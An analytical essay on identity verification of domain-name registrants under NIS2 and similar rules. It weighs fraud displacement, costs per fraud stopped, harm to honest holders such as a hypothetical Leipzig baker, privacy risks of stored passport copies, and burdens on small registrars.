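Belgium holds suspicious .be names until the buyer proves who they are, and DNS Belgium's *The Belgian internet continues to grow* (2026) reports that the registry revoked 20 percent fewer malicious sites in 2025. Complaints from Belgian shoppers give some idea of where the remaining fraud is. The Brussels Times' *Belgians already scammed online out of over €5 million this year* (2025) reported in November that the Economy Ministry had received more than 4,500 complaints about fraudulent shops and dishonest sellers that year. Of these, 1,649 concerned .com sites, 538 .nl sites and only 317, or 7 percent, .be sites.

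DNS Belgium said that this was no coincidence, citing its checks on new names and the 70 suspicious .be sites it had taken down that year. The figures fit that explanation, and they would also fit a move by fraudsters from .be to endings with looser checks. But they don't prove that fraudsters moved, because there is no earlier year to compare them with. If .be already accounted for 7 percent of complaints before the checks began in 2020, there was no shift.

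A fake shop's domain ending is also weak evidence of where the fraudster would otherwise have registered. A gang that sells fake trainers all over Europe would choose .com whatever Belgium did. Many Belgians speak Dutch and shop on Dutch sites, and .nl has more than three times as many names as .be. Relative to its size, .be drew about twice as many of these complaints as .nl, roughly 1.9 per 10,000 names against 0.9. The Dutch registry, SIDN, acts on reports of fake shops. According to its *5,000 reports about fake .nl webshops in 2025*, it disabled 3,600 names that year after their holders would not or could not identify themselves. However, a Dutch name works from the moment of sale, so a fake shop can take money before anyone asks who runs it.

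A convincing test would track operators who were refused .be domains, through the payment accounts or page code they reuse, to see where they set up next. Until someone does this, displacement is a reasonable explanation of the Belgian figures, though not the only one.

### When displacement is only partial

Criminologists studied displacement long before the web, mostly after changes such as better locks or more police on a street. Their reviews often find that only part of the crime moves. One reason is that burglars know certain streets, and working elsewhere takes time and brings new risks. Some also act on an easy opportunity and don't look for another when it disappears.

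Little of this applied to the spammers who left .cn. Their domain names were meaningless strings, and the people who clicked on them evidently didn't care about the ending. A .ru name therefore worked just as well, and displacement was close to complete. Mass phishing from bulk-bought names today works in much the same way.

Fraudsters who depend on a particular domain ending lose more by moving to another. A fake Danish shop looks more convincing under .dk than under .top, so it might lose some customers if it moved. It is uncertain how many, since 18 percent of Belgians said in a survey that they ignore a site's ending. A seller with a well-ranked address loses its visitors if it starts again with a new one, which probably explains why RX-Promotion took the trouble to move a hundred names. Beginners may give up if the first service they try asks for a passport. Displacement should therefore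 be lower for local fake shops and amateurs than for professional phishers, although nobody has measured the difference.

Generative AI weakens one of these restraints, because someone who loses a shop can now rebuild it elsewhere in minutes. Open-weight models would let them do this even if every AI site builder checked its customers.

### What a phisher pays per site

Suppose a phisher needs 200 names. Rose and Aaron found some on sale for as little as $0.49, and many endings cost less than $2. Assume the phisher starts with the $0.49 ending, the next-best one costs $2, and a stolen or hired identity costs an illustrative $20. If the cheap ending begins to require proof of identity, the phisher can either pay for identities or move to the $2 ending. The cost of staying depends on how many names the phisher can register with each identity.

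| Names per identity | Cost per site if only the cheap ending checks | Cost per site if every ending checks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.59 (phisher stays) | $0.59 |
| 10 | $2.00 (phisher moves) | $2.49 |
| 1 | $2.00 (phisher moves) | $20.49 |

A local rule, however strict, can't raise the phisher's cost above the price of the cheapest good substitute. Here that price is $2, which a phisher who earns $10 from each site would readily pay. A universal rule could make the same phisher lose money, but only if it stopped one identity from registering hundreds of names. If a single passport were enough for all 200 names, a worldwide rule would add ten cents per site.

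The universal column also assumes that free subdomains aren't a good substitute. If they are, the phisher can avoid the $20.49 by moving to a free host. *Coverage* therefore has to extend to every cheap product that does the same job, including free hosting and names sold through resellers. It need not include expensive endings, since their price already keeps most phishers away. Governments can also lose coverage by driving suppliers abroad, as India did when VPN companies removed their servers from the country and some kept serving Indian customers from elsewhere.

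*Switching cost* is what the phisher loses by moving. Registrars could raise it by sharing information about banned customers, so that losing one account meant losing the others. Governments have asked ICANN to let them do this. Liu and colleagues thought a higher minimum price everywhere would also slow spammers, but honest buyers would have to pay it too.

A fraudulent site may need only a few days to earn back its cost, so a takedown has to come quickly. A check before the name goes live avoids that problem. Names bought before a rule takes effect are harder to deal with. China gave only three days' notice of its rule, yet spammers still had enough .cn names to last six weeks. Criminals now often hold names for months before using them, because filters trust older names more. Some 2.32 million names created in 2024 reached blocklists only between June and December 2025. The EU's advisory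 group recommended against automatically applying the new checks to existing names, which spares honest owners much trouble but would leave such stockpiles untouched.

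## Costs for small businesses, individuals and small providers

Suspending an honest customer's domain by mistake may do more damage than suspending a criminal's. A fraudster can buy another domain the same day, but a bakery that has printed its web address on its vans and paper bags can't switch as easily.

### A baker's .de domain

Suppose a baker in Leipzig has used one .de domain since 2009 for her website, cake orders and email. She moved the shop in 2023 and forgot to update her registration. She bought the domain from her web designer, a reseller for a larger company that is a member of DENIC.

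In 2026 DENIC's system flags her address. The request for proof passes down the chain to the designer, who emails her. If she misses his email, she next hears from DENIC, with five days left to provide the proof.

She may well think DENIC's email is a scam. It names the larger company, which she has never heard of, and DENIC began sending these notices just after it made a serious error in DNSSEC, the system of digital signatures that protects domain lookups. heise online's *DENIC requests verification of domain owner data* warned that the emails could look like a phishing campaign exploiting that incident. The article gave the deadlines as 7 and 90 days. DENIC now tells holders that its genuine deadlines are always 5 or 83 days, but its *Questions and Answers About NIS 2 Verifications*, written for providers to use with their customers, gives the second as 76. A careful baker who compared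 the two would have reason to think the answer DENIC wrote for providers was fake.

If the baker believes the email and corrects the address in her customer account, she also has to prove the new address. Depending on what her provider offers, she might show documents at a post office or on a video call, or wait for a code in the post, which might not arrive within five days. DENIC tells providers that it cannot pause the procedure or extend a deadline, even in an emergency. The question-and-answer sheet advises customers to phone if their provider hasn't replied within two working days, which could use up two of her last five days. Handling a case by hand can take another 48 hours, according to *DE Domain NIS2 Compliance*, a guide from the wholesale domain service OpenSRS.

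If she misses the deadline, her website and email stop working. If her contact address uses the same domain, she won't receive messages telling her how to fix the problem. OpenSRS warns that one flagged record can suspend every domain linked to it, so she might also lose the site for her catering business. At €300 a day in online orders, a week offline would cost her €2,100, for a domain that costs perhaps €15 a year. Once DENIC ends the contract, she can't use the redemption period in which former holders can normally reclaim a name, because Realtime Register's *DE NIS2* notes that these deletions skip it.

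DENIC found that a single-digit percentage of its data needed verification, according to heise online. One percent of the 18 million .de domains would be 180,000. About 36,000 domains were offline by September. If only one in ten of those belonged to an honest person still using it, 3,600 people would have lost a working domain.

DENIC has a reason to check old registrations, since criminals stockpile domains before using them, but a bakery's domain with 17 years of ordinary use is unlikely to be one of those. Austria has been more cautious with existing holders. In Domain Brief's *Wir prüfen etwa zehn Prozent der neu registrierten Inhaberdaten*, Robert Schischka, who runs the .at registry, said the registry expected to check about 10 percent of newly registered holder data and had set no date for examining unchanged older registrations. Schischka also heads Austria's computer emergency team,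 and he thinks the new rules will do little to prevent attacks.

### The suspensions of 2014

Registrars have already suspended honest customers on a large scale over a much simpler check. Around the start of 2014, most large registrars began applying ICANN's rule that a registrant must answer a verification message within 15 days. By June, registrars with about 75 percent of all generic domains had suspended more than 800,000 domains, according to Domain Incite's *A million domains taken down by email checks*. In October, Domain Name Wire put the total at more than a million.

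Elliot Noss, then chief executive of the registrar Tucows, told ICANN's board that the sites of healthcare providers and community groups had gone down. He implied that most of the owners were innocent, such as people who had changed email addresses since registering. The registrars had no breakdown to prove this, and they disliked the rule because it cost them money. Steve Crocker, who chaired the board, wondered how many of the 800,000 affected domains belonged to criminals.

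Trade figures support the claim that the rule caused many suspensions. Verisign, the registry for .com, had averaged about 400,000 domains on hold for several years, but the number rose in 2014. Verisign's finance chief confirmed the link to the new agreement, Domain Incite reported. It is less clear that the rule was unreasonable. Levine (2014), the reseller of one of the suspended domains, wrote in a mailing-list reply to the article *A million domains taken down by email checks* that registrants only had to click a link, which was "not a big deal". Others on the list asked how many of the addresses were dead and how many registrants had simply not replied, but nobody knew.

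Registrars asked for evidence that the rule helped the police, who had pushed for it. ICANN's chief executive promised an answer by its June meeting in London. In October an ICANN official said he didn't know of any request to the police for such statistics, and Crocker said the police had told him they didn't keep them. More than a decade later, the INFERMAL study could not determine whether email checks reduce phishing.

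Governments now want registrars to verify contact details before a new domain goes live, and GAC's *Registration Data Issues* lists changes to ICANN's contracts as one way to require this. Honest customers might prefer that to the present rule, because someone who overlooked the verification email would have a domain that didn't work yet and would quickly ask why, instead of having their shop go offline after two weeks of trading. Earlier verification would not help people whose registrars ask them to verify again when they change their details.

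### What it costs to stop one fraud

In the example based on Belgium's system, a registry with 20,000 registrations a month held 6,000 of them for checks and stopped 160 of 200 frauds, which is 37.5 checks for each fraud stopped. The table compares this with checking everyone, assuming that each check costs $2 and no fraudster passes one. The last row assumes that four in five of the fraudsters who are stopped set up somewhere else.

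| | Check the riskiest 30% | Check everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a month | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest customers checked | 5,840 | 19,800 |
| Frauds stopped | 160 | 200 |
| Checks per fraud stopped | 37.5 | 100 |
| Cost per fraud stopped | $75 | $200 |
| Cost per fraud stopped if four in five move | $375 | $1,000 |

The extra 14,000 checks stop only 40 more frauds, so each additional fraud stopped takes 350 checks and costs $700. The second column also overstates the number of frauds stopped, since some of the fraudsters the software misses would hire a stand-in and pass the check.

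DNS Belgium labelled 1.64 percent of past .be registrations as malicious, according to slides by SIDN Labs (2023). At that rate, the same filter would need about 23 checks per fraud. In SIDN Labs' *DNS Belgium and SIDN collaborate on ML project*, Maarten Bosteels of DNS Belgium said 200 identity requests to prevent 20 malicious registrations, or ten checks per fraud, would be "a good trade-off". The filter would achieve that ratio only if 3.75 percent of registrations were fraudulent.

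Staff time can cost more than the checks themselves. Suppose software settles three quarters of the 6,000 cases and staff spend 15 minutes on each of the other 1,500. At $40 an hour, that adds $15,000 a month, or $94 per fraud stopped. DNS Belgium planned to check every new registrant but had put the plan on hold by early 2023 because of the workload. The .eu registry, EURid, faced the same problem when the Belgian regulator proposed verifying all registrations. According to eco's *NIS2 Directive*, the minutes of a 2023 workshop, EURid calculated that this would mean seven checks a minute, or nearly 3.7 million a year.

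The checks also take customers' time. If each of the 5,840 honest people spends 20 minutes finding and photographing documents, together they spend about 12 hours for every fraud stopped. Some honest buyers will give up, but a registry can't easily count them because fraudsters who give up also leave requests unanswered. If one in twenty honest buyers gave up, the registry would lose 292 of them a month, nearly two for each fraud stopped.

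Even so, the total isn't large. The fees and staff time in the example come to $27,000 a month, or $1.35 for each of the 20,000 registrations. Thornby & Daughter alone would have taken £36,000 from its customers. If the checks permanently stopped one such shop a month, they would save shoppers more than the registry spent on them. But registrars would bear the cost of protecting shoppers, and $1.35 could be a registrar's whole profit on a domain.

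### Honest people who can't prove who they are

Verification often requires proof of an address as well as a name, and one document may not prove both. The Swiss host Hostpoint tells .de customers that an identity card or passport verifies only the name, while a recent utility bill or account statement can verify both. A lodger whose landlord pays the electricity may not have a utility bill, and a 19-year-old who runs a shop from her parents' house may not either. Sole traders have a related problem if they registered the domain under their workshop's address but receive their bills at home.

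Migrants are more likely to be missing a document or to have one the provider doesn't recognise. A support worker may never have seen an Eritrean passport, and someone who arrived last month probably has no utility bill. The authorities may be holding an asylum seeker's passport. A Dane may finish the identity check in a minute with MitID, Denmark's digital ID, while a Moroccan supplier to the same market waits for someone to read a scanned licence.

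Risk scoring can add to this. Because RegCheck uses a country's record, an honest buyer from a country where many fraudsters register is more likely to face a check, and may also have more trouble passing it.

The software would also wrongly reject about 35 of the example's 5,840 honest people each month, even at the 0.6 percent error rate of the best product in the American contest.

A worldwide rule would exclude many more people than a European one. The World Bank has estimated that roughly 850 million people, mostly in poorer countries, have no official proof of identity. Few of them will want a .de domain, but some might want a cheap .com or a free shop page.

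### Home addresses, critics and passport copies

NIS2 requires registries to publish company details but not personal data, and sole traders can be wrongly treated as companies. On 6 March 2026 the German registrar IONOS began publishing organisations' contact details for every domain ending it sells, according to webhosting.today. It counted anyone who had filled in the "Company" field as an organisation, including self-employed people who had entered a trading name. IONOS told them to delete the entry and put the name under "Additional address" instead. Sole traders who work from home and missed that advice may now have their home address in a public database because of a form they filled in years ago.

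Publishing domain holders' details changes little for many traders, because EU law already requires online businesses to publish their name and address on their sites. It affects clubs and charities more, because DENIC also publishes the data of associations, and a small association often uses its chair's home address. A group that monitors extremists, for example, would have good reason to keep that address off a publicly searchable list.

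For critics of a government, the greater risk is that a provider will hand over its private files. In 2005 a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison for sending a government order about press coverage to a website abroad. The evidence included account records supplied by Yahoo. A registrar that holds a customer's verified name and a copy of their passport could hand over more than Yahoo did.

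Registrars refuse many requests for hidden registration data. ICANN's request service, which forwards these requests to registrars, closed 3,337 of them in its first two years. Registrars granted 29 percent and refused 61 percent, according to Domain Brief's *Warum es kein einheitliches System für Domaindaten gibt*. Practice varies widely, as Tucows reports disclosing data in about 61 percent of the requests it receives through its own system. At the eco workshop, Michele Neylon, who runs the Irish registrar Blacknight, asked what a registrar should do when Russian police want Ukrainian data. Chris Lewis-Evans, a former police officer who works for CleanDNS, advised sending foreign police to the registrar's own national police. That is sensible advice for a registrar in Ireland, but it gives little protection to customers in a country where the police themselves are a threat to them.

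South Korea's experience suggests that identity checks can put both speech and personal data at risk. From 2007 the country required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of one company's popular sites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it had not clearly reduced illegal posts and that users had moved to foreign sites. Because there is less need to trace commenters than shops, the case is better evidence of the risks of checking registrants than of the benefits.

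Opponents of a site can also use checks to silence it. Austria's registry can select a domain for verification after a complaint, so someone who dislikes a blog could report its author's address as false. If the author is afraid to send a passport copy, the whole site goes down. Badiei and Komaitis (2024) point out in *Trust and Safety in Domain Name Governance* that social media platforms can remove a single post, while registrars and registries decide whether an entire site is visible.

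Identity documents that companies collect to make their services safer can leak. In July 2025 hackers published images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they date. The images included about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs submitted for verification. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that attackers might have seen about 70,000 users' identity documents in a breach at a customer support contractor.

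Domain resellers create more copies of customers' identity documents. Sitejet, a website builder used by web agencies, tells them that verification usually requires a copy of the domain owner's identity document and often an official business document. It advises clients to watermark the copy. A watermark such as "for domain verification only" makes a stolen scan harder to reuse, but it doesn't hide the birth date. A baker's passport might end up in her web designer's mailbox, the website builder's support system and the registrar's files.

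### Checks that take less from honest customers

Some customers could verify their identity without sending any documents. DENIC's *Identity verification* lets providers use records of a direct debit, transfer or card payment as evidence. A provider that has collected a customer's fee from her bank account every year since 2009 could use those payments to verify her name, although a new address might need separate proof. This method suits long-standing customers better than new ones, because a fraudster can pay from the account of someone hired for the purpose.

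Electronic identity avoids the passport copy. EU member states are supposed to offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, which will let them share a verified name without the rest of the document. People without a wallet would still need another way to pass. Where a provider does have to see a document, it could delete the image after the check and keep only the method, date and result. DENIC already receives only the result from providers, which keep the evidence themselves. If providers deleted the images, however, investigators would lose the repeated backgrounds that can link accounts. A provider might therefore keep the images for the first few months, when a new account is riskiest.

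The timing of a check matters as much as its content. DNS Belgium checks new registrants before activating their domains, so a failed check doesn't take a working shop offline. Its legal manager, Peter Vergote, said at the eco workshop that the holder can keep the inactive name until the yearly renewal. He was wary of deleting old registrations because a failed check may mean only that the contact details are out of date. For a domain like the baker's, a registry could block sales and transfers until she responds, and take the site offline only if somebody reports abuse. A criminal with a stockpile of old domains could still use them for a first attack, a risk that DENIC's approach reduces.

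CENTR recommends giving registrants a reasonable time to answer, but DENIC's final five days are hardly enough. The kind of appeal CENTR wants would help the baker only if the registry put her site back online during the appeal. The appeal would also have to go to a person who can accept unusual evidence, such as a letter from a refugee shelter, because another automatic check would probably fail for the same reason as the first.

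Registries can limit what they publish without hiding companies. Gemma Carolillo of the European Commission told the workshop that a company could list a contact email address that doesn't reveal anyone's name. Registrars could also ask sole traders directly whether an address is their home, instead of inferring this from a field in an old form.

Some measures add no requirements for customers. Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, rewards registrars for healthy patterns of registration. Its general counsel told the same workshop that this had reduced abuse by about 76 percent, and that registration data were not essential to fighting abuse under generic domain endings. The figure is the registry's own, and some of the abusers probably moved to other endings, as they do after identity checks.

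### Small registrars and hosts

Much of the cost of verification is fixed, so small sellers pay more per sale. If software and legal advice cost €10,000 a year, a registrar with 500,000 new domains would pay two cents per domain, while a web agency that sells 200 would pay €50, several times what it charges for the domain.

Resellers also have to rebuild their ordering systems. Openprovider, a Dutch wholesaler, warned its resellers that the new verification rules "may break your existing code", webhosting.today reported. A seller of several countries' domains needs different deadlines and forms for each. Lars Steffen of eco said there could be up to 27 different procedures in the EU. At the workshop, Amadeu Abril i Abril of COREhub, a registrar that sells only through resellers, thought it impossible to build one consistent system for so many combinations of registry, reseller and customer.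 CENTR expects the burden to drive smaller firms out of the market. Some small registries also struggle because they lack automated tools and access to official registers, according to Domain Brief.

Other duties under NIS2 add to small providers' costs. Dobler (2026), in *Österreichischer Hoster verkauft wegen NIS2 keine E-Mail-Postfächer für 1 Euro*, reports that an Austrian host doesn't sell one-euro mailboxes because of the directive, which covers even small mailbox providers. This cost comes from regulating hosts generally, not from identity checks, but a small firm pays for both out of the same income.

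Exempting small firms would be the simplest way to cut their costs, but fraudsters could find the exempt sellers within days. NiceNIC's record shows that a fairly small seller can serve mostly criminals. A large seller could also split its business among many tiny resellers to qualify for the exemption. The EU therefore has good reason to cover sellers of every size in Article 28 of NIS2, even though it exempts small marketplaces from checking their traders.

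A wholesaler can do most of the verification work for small resellers, so their customers are still checked. DENIC lets its members do all the verification for their resellers. COREhub sends verification emails with the reseller's own name and logo, which may make customers less suspicious of them. But the wholesaler remains responsible for mistakes, so it may refuse resellers it considers risky, as banks do with whole categories of customers. A reseller dropped by one wholesaler could try another, but the new one would probably ask why it was dropped.

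Governments could also vary the paperwork with a seller's record. A three-person agency whose customers' domains have never appeared on a blocklist could verify new customers by their payment records and a phone call, and write a one-page description of its procedure. An agency with repeated abuse by its customers would have to ask for documents. Because it could close and reopen under a new name, all new sellers, including honest ones, would need to start with the stricter checks.
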